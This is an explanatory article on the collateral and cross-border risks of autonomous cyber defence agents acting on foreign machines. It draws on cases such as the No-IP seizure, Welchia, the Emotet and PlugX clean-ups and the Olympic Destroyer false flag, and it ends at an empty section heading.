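# Collateral effects when autonomous cyber defence acts on infrastructure in other countries

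## Automated cyber defence and the point at which it leaves the defender's network

Automated cyber defence is the use of software to detect attacks on computers and networks and respond faster than people can. Its simplest forms are decades old. An antivirus program deletes a file that matches a known pattern, and a firewall drops traffic from an address on a list. Newer systems choose among several responses depending on what is happening on the network. A *defensive agent* is software that detects an attack, then chooses and carries out responses with little or no human approval of each step.

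Such software acts mostly on machines the defender owns, but it can also act on the apparent source of an attack. Attackers usually route their traffic through machines they have hijacked or rented, often in countries that have no part in the dispute, so a response aimed at the source may affect a bystander's server in an allied or uninvolved state. An *active response* is a defensive action that changes something on a machine or network the defender does not own. The *acting state* is the state whose agency or contractor carries out the response, and the *host state* is the state where the affected machine is located.

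### Sense, decide, act

A defensive agent repeatedly senses, decides and acts. Much of the published thinking on how to build one comes from a research group that NATO set up in 2016. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas et al., 2018) lists the five kinds of data that participants at a 2017 workshop in Prague said an agent can draw on: network traffic, event logs, hardware readings, records of what the operating system is doing, and high-level inputs such as the goals of the current mission. The agent searches this data for signatures (patterns left by known attacks) or for abnormal behaviour. Signatures are by far the more common method because they take little computing power, but they produce false alarms and work only as well as the defender's prior knowledge of how attackers get in.

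Deciding what to do is harder, because an agent never has a complete or fully accurate picture of its surroundings and must infer part of it. It then plans a sequence of actions that should improve the present state, with branches for what it may observe along the way. The NATO group published a reference design for this kind of agent in 2018 and a major revision, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* by Kott, Théron and colleagues, in September 2019.

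An invented attack in that design illustrates the loop on machines that all belong to the defender. Malware enters an army vehicle through the mechanics' maintenance equipment and scans the vehicle's internal network for the battle management system. The agent on the infected computer detects the scan and alerts the agents on the other computers. The malware still breaks into the battle management system and alters a configuration file. No maintenance was scheduled then, so the agent there treats the change as suspicious and starts diagnostics. When the malware moves on to the radio, the agent there has already been warned and blocks any configuration change made without higher privileges. The malware stalls, the agents isolate their systems from one another, and the maintenance team finds the malware.

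Plenty of existing security software does something similar without being fully an agent. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) distinguishes the two by how the response is chosen. A conventional playbook carries out a step that somebody approved in advance, whereas an agent assesses the context and picks among several permitted steps. People approve the agent's design and limits, but not each response. According to the paper, most systems in service remain tightly bound by rules and human oversight, and fully agentic defence is "largely conceptual or early stage".

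The argument for going further is speed. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop a cascade of failures, while the procedures regulators expect take minutes or longer. Attackers have also become faster. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), Microsoft linked a tool called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruder planted web shells (small scripts that give remote control of a server) on three servers within 13 minutes. A month earlier, Google had attributed what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers' use of these tools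 gave them speed but sacrificed stealth, leaving noisy traces.

Thirteen minutes is enough time for a person on shift to notice that something is wrong, but probably not enough to investigate, find whoever can approve a response, and carry it out.

### The machines between attacker and victim

A *relay* is a hijacked or rented machine through which an attacker passes traffic to hide its origin. It might be a home router with outdated software or a virtual server rented under a false name. The victim sees only the relay's address. Attackers can chain several relays in different countries, so a defender tracing the attack has to get information from each one in turn.

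A *botnet* is a set of infected computers that an attacker controls, usually without their owners' knowledge. The computers keep doing their ordinary work, so switching one off disrupts whoever relies on it. The attacker sends them instructions from a *command server*. Malware often finds that server by looking up a domain name, as a browser does to find a website, so the attacker can move the server to new hardware without updating every infected computer.

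Spoofing is easily confused with relaying. A spoofed packet carries a forged sender address, and any reply goes to that address, so spoofing suits a flood of one-way traffic better than an intrusion, which needs two-way communication. Relayed traffic carries the real address of the relay that sent it. In both cases, the source address is poor evidence of who is attacking.

### Responses in order of reach

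A defender who has detected an attack can do any of the following, starting with what lies closest to home.

1. Isolate its own machine. The agent cuts an infected computer off from the network, so that the malware can neither spread nor receive orders. The computer's users lose it as well.
2. Block traffic at the border of its network. A firewall drops everything that arrives from a suspect address. Nothing changes on the far machine, although innocent users who share the address lose contact too.
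3. Redirect the attacker's domain. The organisation that keeps the register of domain names changes an entry, and the name of the command server now leads to a machine under the defender's control. Infected computers everywhere start reporting to the defender. The malware stays on them, without instructions.
4. Enter a foreign machine and delete the malware. The defender uses the malware's own control channel, or a weakness in the machine, to run commands on it. If all goes well the machine keeps working and its owner notices nothing.
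5. Disable a foreign server, for instance by wiping it or by flooding it with traffic. Whatever else ran on that server stops too.

Active response begins with the third of these, redirection, because the register of domain names does not belong to the defender. Redirection is the mildest kind of active response because the register's operator makes the change, either willingly or under a court order. (A defender who changes only how its own network looks up the name is only blocking it.) The last two do not require agreement from anyone on the other side, and deletion involves running the defender's commands on someone else's computer.

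This distinction is based on ownership, and it does not predict harm very well. Yazdinejad and colleagues note that automated blocking may affect outside operators before anyone has notified them, and that rerouting traffic in one power grid may disturb its neighbours. Neither measure is an active response, but the effects of both can cross a border. A careful deletion on a foreign router is an active response, even though it may do no damage.

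The case for machine speed also looks much stronger inside the defender's network than outside it. The substation and the army vehicle are both examples of containment at home, and *AI in Cyber Conflict*, from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, recounts a recent real one. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected intruders in its own network almost instantly with the help of AI agents. If fast isolation and blocking hold the attacker off, people may have hours to decide whether to touch anything abroad. An agent needs to act abroad within seconds only where containment fails or is too disruptive.

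Active response is already routine when people make the decisions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) that cloud, telecommunications and other technology companies regularly work with the US Justice Department to identify and disrupt botnets. The firm adds that a company "hacking back" at an intruder may break cybercrime laws and invite further attacks.

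### From MonsterMind to the 2026 strategy

The idea of letting software strike back by itself reached the public in August 2014, when *Wired* published an article by James Bamford based on interviews with Edward Snowden in Moscow. Snowden, a former contractor who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, described a programme called MonsterMind, then "in the works". The software would continuously monitor traffic for patterns that indicated a foreign cyberattack, and it could retaliate with no human involvement.

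Snowden objected that an automated counterattack could hit the wrong party, because attackers often go through other countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* quotes his example, in which someone in China makes an attack look Russian, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". He also objected on privacy grounds, saying that to spot attacks this way the NSA would first need secret access to virtually all private communications coming into the United States from overseas.

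The report's reliability is uncertain. SecurityWeek attributed the disclosure to a leaked document, while The Christian Science Monitor attributed it to the interviews. The NSA declined to comment on the specifics, and no government has confirmed that MonsterMind existed or was ever switched on. The interviews also include an equally uncertain claim that in 2012 the NSA tried to hack into a major Syrian internet router and accidentally wrecked it, temporarily crippling internet access in the country. If that happened, people did it rather than an agent, but it would still be a useful warning about the fourth response in the list above, because just getting into a machine can break it.

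The NATO group, by contrast, designed an agent that stays on friendly computers. It is intended for a vehicle, ship or drone whose radio links the enemy is jamming, so that experts cannot help remotely and the crew has neither the time nor the skill to respond. The agent may delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resides, and under rules of engagement. It may copy itself only from one friendly computer to another, and only in exceptional, well-specified conditions. Kott and colleagues use this restriction on copying to answer an old criticism of "good viruses", programs that spread between computers to repair them. They argue that an agent that moves only between authorised, cooperating computers is not a virus.

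The group acknowledges that the agent may "break" a friendly computer or destroy important data, and accepts this risk because in battle the alternative may be death or destruction. That argument is weaker for a server in another country, because its owner, unlike a commander risking the army's own vehicle, has not accepted the risk. The group also required the agent to stay on friendly machines. In 2019, however, it knew of no existing agent with the abilities it described, so nobody had yet had to show that this restriction would hold in a working one, which is a technical problem in its own right.

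Official language has since extended beyond the defender's own network. In the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, the US administration undertook to adopt agentic AI quickly, and to encourage its use, to "securely scale network defense and disruption". Defence can be confined to one's own network, but disruption, in the ordinary sense of the word, affects somebody else's. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reads the sentence as a shift from AI as a security tool to autonomous agents as instruments of offensive disruption as well as defence. That seems a fair reading, particularly as the strategy also refers to defeating adversaries "before they breach our networks", in line with the established US doctrine of operating outside American networks. But the sentence does not specify how much an agent may do without approval, or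 against whose machines. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) observed five days after the strategy's publication that the promised action plan did not appear to have been released with it. The administration later issued a memo on cyber operations that private firms carry out on the government's behalf, and an article in Just Security found nothing in it that prohibits agentic activity.

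Japan began operating an active cyber defence programme on 1 October 2026 to stop major attacks pre-emptively, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). The framework allows limited disruption of attack infrastructure, and Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) warns hosting companies that they may encounter action against malicious systems on their equipment. The framework gives powers and duties to government and industry, but its adoption does not show that software in Japan acts abroad on its own.

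As of early December 2026, no publicly confirmed case of a fully autonomous defensive action against a foreign machine is known. Governments keep such operations secret, and the owner of a disabled server might not be able to tell whether a person or a program gave the command, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. With no confirmed cases to study, the available evidence on collateral effects comes largely from operations that people planned and ran. Applying that evidence to autonomous agents requires a separate justification each time.

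### The hospital example

An invented case makes the choices concrete. Someone is carrying out a destructive attack on the hospitals of state A. The traffic reaches them through a hijacked router in state B, which is A's ally. A rented cloud server in state C, an uninvolved state, steers the attack, and nobody knows who operates it. State A has a defensive agent that can disable either machine within seconds. (In Snowden's story the hospital was the bystander; here the hospitals are the victims.)

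The router is a relay and the cloud server is a command server. If the agent acts on either, A becomes the acting state and B or C becomes the host state. The agent would act within seconds, so A would have no time to telephone either government first.

Acting only inside A's networks has drawbacks in this case. Isolating the hospitals' computers stops the damage from spreading, but it also takes patient records offline, which may be part of what the attacker wants. Blocking the router's address at A's border takes little effort but closes only this one path, and an attacker with a botnet can return through another relay, perhaps within minutes.

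Redirecting a domain would help only if the attacker's software finds the server by domain name rather than by numerical address. The agent could enter the router in B and remove the malware, which might ruin the router, or it could disable the router and cut off everyone who connects to the internet through it. Disabling the server in C would do most to stop the attack, because it would stop instructions from reaching every relay at once. But C has the least connection to the dispute, and other customers may share the server's hardware. Malware already inside the hospitals may also keep running without instructions, in which case A would still have to isolate its own machines.

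## How a defensive action reaches machines in other countries

A defensive action can affect a machine abroad because the defender meant it to, or because something went wrong. In the hospital example, disabling the rented server in state C is an intended effect, even if A regrets it. If the action also takes down a dental practice's appointment system on the same hardware, that effect is accidental. A state can avoid intended effects by deciding not to act, but avoiding accidental ones takes knowledge about the target that an agent may not have in the few seconds available.

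### What else runs on the target

The owner of a relay is usually another victim. Emotet, a botnet that spread through spam e-mail until police took it over in 2021, distributed its malware from servers around the world. According to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, these were typically web servers that had been hacked, apparently without their owners' knowledge. Disabling one would also take down its owner's website.

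An internet address often serves many people besides its owner. Addresses of the older type, IPv4, are scarce, so internet providers and hosting companies put many customers behind one. Giotsas and Fayed write in *One IP address, many users* that a single IPv4 address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of users.

The numbers for websites are larger still. OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* covers the first five months of 2026, when Spanish internet providers were blocking addresses during football matches to stop pirated streams. OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, checked which of 9.2 million popular domains pointed to the blocked addresses. One address belonging to the website builder Squarespace served 18,592 of them. Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for other people's websites, had 2,218 blocked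 addresses serving 501,305 domains, roughly 226 each, but Amazon's 4,286 blocked addresses served only 11,647 domains, fewer than three each.

The number of other websites that share an address depends heavily on what kind of service owns it, and an agent could look that up in advance. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) examined addresses on security blocklists, including a list of machines that had recently tried to guess passwords by brute force. It found that almost half of the blocklisted addresses that hosted any known domain hosted only one. Many actions against such addresses would therefore affect no other website, but a few would affect thousands.

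These studies count the names that lead to an address, rather than who would be affected if a machine failed. A Cloudflare address forwards traffic to servers elsewhere, so wiping one of those servers would leave the other sites that share the address running. A rented virtual server can have its own address and still share a physical machine and a network connection with other customers, whom an address lookup would not reveal. In the hospital example, those customers should be unaffected if the agent wipes only the attacker's virtual server in C, but they may also lose their connection if it floods the server with traffic.

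### Where the machine is, and who has it now

An agent that has to respect borders must know which country a machine is in, and often it has only the machine's IP address to work from. Commercial databases assign a location to each range of addresses. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, tested four of these databases against 37,302 observations from measurement devices and school connections at known positions in 175 countries. Depending on the database, the median error was 3–16 km on fixed networks and 179–207 km on mobile networks. The databases misplaced 9–20% of the European observations by more than 100 km, compared with 53–61% in Asia and 66–72% in Africa. Much of the error arises because each range gets only one location, while about 70% of the mobile ranges covered machines more than 100 km apart.

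A 200 km location error does not lead an agent across a border if the true and recorded locations are in the same country. Nabi and colleagues found that each database put fewer than 1% of observations in the wrong country, but the errors were clustered. Some confused neighbouring countries, such as German addresses recorded as French. Others involved countries far apart, and two of the four databases each recorded 167 satellite connections in Fiji as being in the United States. An agent ordered to act only within the United States would have treated all of these as domestic, and checking one of the two databases against the other would not have exposed the error.

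The 1% figure is probably too low for the machines that attackers use. Nabi and colleagues left out addresses that appeared in several places because these were likely to be private relay services or shared gateways, and an attacker might well use either. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) examined addresses whose recorded locations looked wrong. It relocated some of them by measuring how long signals took to travel, and about 1,900 of those, or 30%, were in a different country from the one in the databases. Because the paper sampled suspicious cases, 30% is far too high as a general rate. The rate for relays and command servers may lie anywhere between the two figures.

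An agent also can't rely on a database to show which of its entries are unreliable. MaxMind, one of the four databases, publishes a radius within which each address should lie, but Nabi and colleagues found that the true position was outside it in 51% of cases.

Even a correct entry in a list of targets can go out of date. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked 152,137 addresses where people had left Ollama, a program for running AI language models, open to the internet. About 26% of the addresses appeared on only one day, the median was five days, and 4.4% appeared on 180 days or more. These figures suggest how quickly a list can go out of date, but they don't show how fast addresses pass to new owners, because an address may also drop out when its owner closes the program to outsiders. The risk is small when an agent acts seconds after detection, but greater when it works from a list compiled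 last week or returns to an address it recorded during an earlier attack.

Cloud computing also makes it harder to tell which country a system is in, because a customer can shut down a server in one region and start the same software in another within minutes, often automatically. How often these moves cross a border is not well measured. Some addresses are in several countries at once. In a method called anycast, an operator announces the same address from many places, and the network takes each user to a nearby copy of the service. An agent in state A that tests the address reaches the copy near A and learns little about the other copies or who relies on them.

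### The No-IP seizure

In June 2014 Microsoft set out to disrupt two botnets that used No-IP, a dynamic DNS service. Dynamic DNS gives a computer a fixed name even when its address changes, so that people can reach a home or office machine from elsewhere. Microsoft went to a federal court in Nevada without telling No-IP, and the judge ordered the domain registries to point 23 of No-IP's domains to Microsoft's name servers.

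According to the US digital-rights group EFF, Microsoft planned to drop requests for about 18,000 malicious names and answer all others as before. It apparently lacked the capacity to answer the others. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* reports that nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable. EFF calculated that the seizure was 99.6% overbroad. Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, but *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reported that the last users did not get their service back for nearly a week.

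The target list also appears to have been out of date. No-IP's marketing manager told Krebs on Security (2014) that the company could find only a little more than 2,000 of the listed names still active. That count comes from an angry party to the dispute, but some botnet names would likely have gone inactive between the investigation and the court order. The Register (2014) still credited the seizure with a significant effect on the malware operators. The dispute ended in a confidential settlement, and Microsoft accepted that No-IP's parent company had not knowingly been involved.

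The change applied to anyone who looked up a No-IP name, so an order from a court in Nevada cut people off wherever they were. None of the published figures separates users in the United States from users abroad.

People planned this redirection, and a judge approved it. Most of the damage occurred because the defender's own equipment failed to carry innocent traffic, not because innocent names were mistaken for malicious ones. Defenders can easily overlook this risk when they are focused on the attacker. EFF argues that No-IP could have corrected the error if anyone had told it about the case. An agent acting within seconds has no time to consult the provider, so it would need the provider's answer beforehand.

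### Fast blocking of addresses, as an analogy

The best measurements of what happens when someone acts on addresses quickly and with little checking come from efforts to block pirated football streams. This is only an analogy, because the blocking happens inside one country's networks and the blocked server keeps running for everyone else. But the targets are chosen much as a hurried defensive agent would choose them.

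Italy's Piracy Shield platform requires internet providers to block any IP address or domain name within 30 minutes of a rights holder reporting it. Neither the regulator nor the provider assesses the report first. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, reconstructed the secret blocklist from leaked data and checked it against two public lookup tools. Between February 2024 and June 2025, 10,918 IP addresses were added to the list. Only 2.5% were in Italy, and 38% were in the Netherlands.

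The researchers then searched for domain names that were not on the list but depended on something that was. They found 7,114 still affected in June 2025. Of these, 1,931 returned a web page, which the researchers checked by hand. They found that 510 were unrelated to streaming and 617 were related, and they could not classify the other 804. The 510 included the websites of a car mechanic and a nunnery, and 19 Albanian websites that shared one address. Sommese and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound because they could not see every domain and tested only websites, not other services. The worst case came less than a month after the platform started, when a block on one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy.

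People can also depend on a machine without keeping anything on it. A company's website may run on one server and its e-mail on another, while a third, the name server, holds the records that tell other computers where to find both. Among the domains affected earlier in the period, 782 had mail servers on blocked addresses and 397 had name servers there. In October 2024 a rights holder reported a subdomain that Google uses to deliver files, and Google Drive and YouTube stopped working in Italy for several hours. Sommese and colleagues also found blocked addresses belonging to firms that protect websites from floods of traffic, so a site that moved to one of those addresses during an attack might have become unreachable for Italian users.

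One case involved both this problem and a new user of the blocked address. The platform blocked an address of the German hosting company Hetzner in February 2024. By May, a legitimate Portuguese hosting provider was renting it, and 325 domain names relied on it as a name server. The provider noticed that it had lost e-mail contact with Italian customers and asked Hetzner for a different address, but never learned about the block. On average, the domains in the study remained affected for about 320 days.

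An expiry time would have prevented much of that, but it does not make a block more precise. In Spain, providers lift the blocks shortly after each match, but OONI found that blocking between 4 and 20 addresses within an hour could still affect more than 400,000 domains.

The effect on the pirates was often brief. Of the 6,630 blocked domain names that Sommese and colleagues could track, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address that was not on the blocklist. This supports the worry in the hospital example that an attacker cut off at the router in B would soon return through another relay.

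An agent that wipes a server harms a shop hosted there more than a Piracy Shield block would, because the shop loses all its visitors, not only those in Italy, and possibly its data.

### Welchia, the fix that spread by itself

In August 2003 the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Another worm, Welchia, soon began spreading through the same flaw and was apparently meant to help. It deleted Blaster's program file, then tried to download Microsoft's patch from the Windows Update site, install it and restart the computer (InternetNews, *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*).

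Most of the trouble came from how Welchia spread. It flooded networks with ICMP messages, the short signals computers use to test whether another machine is there. The security company Symantec reported "severe disruptions" inside large enterprises and raised its threat rating from level 2 to level 4. Some administrators could not reach their own systems to clean up after Blaster. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that web services on 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps PCs came almost to a standstill. The Navy already had the patch, which it had tested for a month and was preparing to install that week.

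Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote on the Bugtraq security mailing list that the Navy's experience "should be the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. To avoid this sort of failure, the NATO group's design allows an agent to copy itself only between friendly computers. Even a better-written worm that searched for new machines more quietly would have no list of targets. It would go wherever it found the flaw, and would cross borders unless something in every copy stopped it. It would also patch machines whose owners were delaying the patch for a reason, as the Navy was.

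### Clean-ups that reached abroad on purpose

Police have since found a way to remove malware from foreign computers without releasing anything that spreads. Whoever controls a botnet's command server can answer the infected computers' requests with an instruction that disables the malware. The foreign computer initiates the connection, but the effect on it is intended. People planned and ran each of the operations that follow.

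Researchers at the Czech antivirus company Avast found a design flaw in how the Retadup worm communicated with its command server, which was at a hosting company near Paris, and proposed a clean-up to the French gendarmerie. SecurityWeek reported that the gendarmerie obtained a copy of the server from the hosting company and gave Avast a version without victims' private information, which showed that most of the infected computers were in Latin America. In 2019, the gendarmerie replaced the server with one of its own. *French police hijack botnet, kill 850,000 malwares remotely*, in International Business Times, quotes Avast as saying that the new server's reply "caused connected pieces of the malware to self-destruct". The operation removed 850,000 infections.

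Accounts differ on what the server sent. The Hacker News (2019) explained that the flaw allowed removal without running extra code on the victims' computers. *France, Cyber Operations and Sovereignty* (Kenny, 2021) describes a modified version of the malware going out to computers in 140 states. The difference matters because telling a program to stop is less risky than installing another one.

The French hosting company cooperated, and according to NDTV the FBI helped. Kenny concludes that the operation appears to have gone ahead without the consent of any of the states where the infected computers were. Whether that was lawful depends on how one reads the rules on sovereignty. None of these accounts mentions damage to a victim's computer, but this is limited evidence that the clean-up was safe, because more than 85% of the victims had no third-party security software and most presumably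 never knew that they had the worm. If a computer in Peru had crashed during the clean-up, its owner would have had no reason to connect the crash with the French police.

The 2021 operation against Emotet was larger and more intrusive. According to the US Department of Justice, six countries took action and three more assisted. Police in some of these countries replaced the malware on Emotet servers in their own jurisdiction with a file they had written. Infected computers then downloaded the file during a routine Emotet update, which cut them off from the botnet's operators. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected over the previous nine months or so.

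It is less clear what happened to the command servers. According to Kenny, authorities used three main servers, two of them in the Netherlands, to take control of at least 700 further command servers in more than 90 states. The Hacker News (2021) likewise reported at least 700 servers "taken down from the inside". The US account describes replacing files only on servers within the participating jurisdictions, but it may cover a different part of the operation. If Kenny is right, police altered servers in more than 80 states that took no part. The FBI did notify authorities in more than 50 countries that local hosting companies had addresses Emotet had compromised, but that is different from asking those countries for permission to act.

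The police file also contained a timer that would uninstall Emotet on 25 April 2021, about three months later. SecurityWeek reported that the routine removed Emotet's services and the setting that started it automatically, but left other files in place. It did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, which in some cases included ransomware. TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that Malwarebytes researchers found a small fault in the routine, which tried to move the malware file to a temporary folder and failed. The fault seems to have harmed nobody, but it was in code that several police forces had months to prepare and that would run on computers they did not own. An agent that writes or selects a removal routine during an attack would have far less time to find such a fault.

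The 2024 to 2025 operation against PlugX is the one in which the organisers asked national authorities before acting. PlugX is a spying tool common among groups linked to China, and one version spreads through USB drives. In September 2023 the French security firm Sekoia bought, for $7, an internet address that this version used for its command server. The Hacker News (2024) reported that nearly 100,000 addresses were soon contacting it every day, and The Record put the infections in more than 170 countries. The slides for *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) show that the malware was so weakly protected that whoever held the address could easily command the infected computers. Sekoia could therefore have sent the removal command everywhere at once, but it left the decision to national authorities because of the legal risk.

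Sekoia could remove PlugX from infected computers in two ways. It could send the worm's built-in command to delete itself, or it could send a more complex program that would also clean any infected USB drive connected at the time and restore the user's files on it. The campaign mostly used the built-in command because it was less intrusive. Neither method could reach computers without an internet connection or USB drives that weren't plugged in, and SecurityWeek noted that the worm might come back as a result.

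Asking countries for agreement made the operation much smaller. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries requested records of their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in a clean-up and 10 went ahead. Each country could use a portal to choose which networks or address ranges to clean. The first clean-ups began in July 2024, ten months after Sekoia took over the address, and by the end the server had sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses. Sekoia said the number of addresses was low because the participating countries were not the worst affected and some had listed only particular networks.

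The United States used the French technique for its own clean-up. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) reports that the operation removed the malware from about 4,258 US computers and networks. The FBI acted only on machines in the United States, as it had in its earlier operation against the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked routers.

No harm from the PlugX commands has come to light, although the same caution applies as with Retadup. The server sent almost 11 commands for each address, which shows how loosely addresses correspond to computers. Several infected computers may have shared an address, or the same computer may have caught the worm again from a USB drive. The portal also relied on knowing which addresses belonged to which country. If the database error of up to 1% applied here, as many as 55 of the 5,539 addresses might have been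 in a country that had not agreed. Countries could largely avoid this problem by naming particular networks, as some did.

All three clean-ups depended on control of a command server and long study of the malware beforehand. State A has neither in the hospital example. The French gendarmerie could copy the Retadup server because a French company hosted it, but the server controlling the attack on A's hospitals is in C. To send a removal command from that server, A would have to have its agent break in or wait for C's help.

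## Errors in identifying the attacker

A defensive agent that has detected an attack can try to identify the machine sending the traffic, whoever controls that machine, and the state responsible, if any. Herbert Lin's paper for the Hoover Institution makes much the same distinction between the machine, the human operator and the responsible party. *Technical attribution* means finding which machine and which group carried out an attack. *Legal attribution* means establishing that the attack counts as the act of a particular state under international law. Before identifying an attacker, the agent has to determine whether there is one. The journal version of Lin's paper, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, notes that a system may misbehave because of a flaw that got into a program by accident.

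The owner of a machine that an attacker uses as a relay is usually another victim. An agent that knows only that an attacker is using the machine does not know whom it would harm by wiping the disk.

How much the agent needs to know depends on what it is trying to do. To stop the traffic, it may only need to identify the machine. A *countermeasure* requires the right answer to all three questions, because it is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state may take against the state that wronged it. Yamaguchi (2025), in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a commentary from Japan's defence research institute on the country's active cyber defence laws, points out that an attack by a criminal gang with no state behind it does not in itself violate another state's sovereignty. He adds that a false flag, evidence planted to incriminate someone else, may mislead the officials who have to judge this.

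### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent is looking at 2,000 foreign machines that have sent hostile traffic. Attackers own or rent 5% of them, and the rest are relays that belong to bystanders. A classifier recognises 95% of the attackers' machines and mistakes 5% of the bystanders' machines for attackers' ones. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 machines that attackers own, and also 95 of the 1,900 that they don't. A machine that the classifier flags as attacker-owned really is attacker-owned only half the time:

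0.95 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5

The result depends heavily on what share of the machines attackers own. If they owned 20%, the flag would be right 83% of the time, but if they owned 1%, it would be right only 16% of the time. Nobody knows the real share, and it surely differs between home routers and rented cloud servers. At a share of 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.26% for the flag to be right 95% of the time.

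Errors also build up from one question to the next. In an invented example, an agent identifies the right machine with probability 0.95. If it has the right machine, it identifies who controls it with probability 0.9, and if it has both right, it names the right state with probability 0.8. All three answers are then right with probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%. To get all three right 95% of the time, the agent would need to be right about 98.3% of the time at each step. An agent can therefore be reliable enough to block traffic but still be unreliable at identifying which state to blame.

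In the hospital example, the agent can be fairly sure that the attack passes through the router in B. The attacker and the hospitals are exchanging traffic through it, which rules out a forged address. If A only wants to stop that traffic, the 95% figure is the relevant one, although the agent should assume that the router belongs to a bystander.

The server in C is harder to identify. The hospitals' logs show the router's address, so A has to infer the server's role from the malware or from records on the router. Nobody knows who operates the server, and from outside, a server the attacker rented looks much like one the attacker hijacked from a paying customer. Under the assumptions above, if A's classifier flags the server as attacker-owned, the flag is no more likely to be right than wrong. If A calls its action a countermeasure, it will be wrong about something essential roughly one time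 in three, and may be held responsible for the mistake. The server's location in C is not evidence that C is responsible for the attack.

### Solar Sunrise, Olympic Destroyer and Turla

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified US military systems while the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Gulf for a possible conflict with Iraq. Investigators, who named the case Solar Sunrise, found that the intruders had come through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). The route and timing suggested that Iraq was responsible. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre warned President Clinton that a real cyber war could be starting and that Iraq might be behind it.

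The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a third in Israel who was guiding them. Finding them took about three weeks. Harvard University, whose computers the intruders had also used as a relay, handed over its records, and a court authorised a wiretap on data traffic. An FBI memo in the National Security Archive records that agents searched the Californians' homes on 25 February and that both confessed. Investigators had correctly identified Emirnet as part of the route, but the error was to infer from a relay's location that a state was responsible. A quick strike on Emirnet would have hit a provider in an uninvolved country, and Iraq might have read it as the start of the war.

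In the next case, the attackers deliberately left misleading evidence. Malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on 9 February 2018. Within days, researchers had found features that they associated with groups in China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case study from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. Some of that overlap may not have been deliberate, because two unrelated groups may take code from the same source, as the security research group Cisco Talos noted.

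The clue that looked strongest by far was the Rich header, a hidden block that Microsoft's programming tools add to the files they produce, listing the tools that built the program. On 13 February the security company Kaspersky found that the header in the malware's file-wiping component was identical to one from Lazarus, a North Korean group. But the header listed Visual Studio 6, and the program referred to a library that did not exist when that version came out. The program also contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky also found a genuine-looking header in another version of the wiper, which the attackers had apparently built in a hurry just after striking hotels near the Games.

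Software that compared fingerprints would have found an exact match and blamed North Korea. Kaspersky's analysts held back because the match "seemed too good to be true", and Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published on 14 February, also named nobody and raised the possibility of a false flag. The United States gave its official answer 32 months after the attack, when the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, the indictment alleges that the hackers designed the code to look like the work of Lazarus. Governments may have known privately who was responsible much sooner.

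The NSA (2019) reported in an advisory with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that Turla, a group widely reported to be linked to Russia, had obtained Iranian hacking tools and searched for Iranian back doors at addresses in at least 35 countries. Turla had also broken into an Iranian group's command servers and used them to install its own malware on victims' machines. The Iranians who ran the tools were almost certainly unaware of this. Anyone who traced such an attack to the command server and correctly identified the server's owner would have blamed Iran for Turla's operation.

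Investigators had also been misled about the tools in the opposite direction. The NCSC published two advisories in late 2017 and early 2018 about Turla's use of two tools, Neuron and Nautilus. The agencies concluded that the tools were very likely Iranian only after studying more victims. On some machines, a tool had apparently been installed from an address associated with Iranian groups, and Turla had connected to it later. Computer Weekly reported that the investigation took two years.

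### Tests of automated attribution

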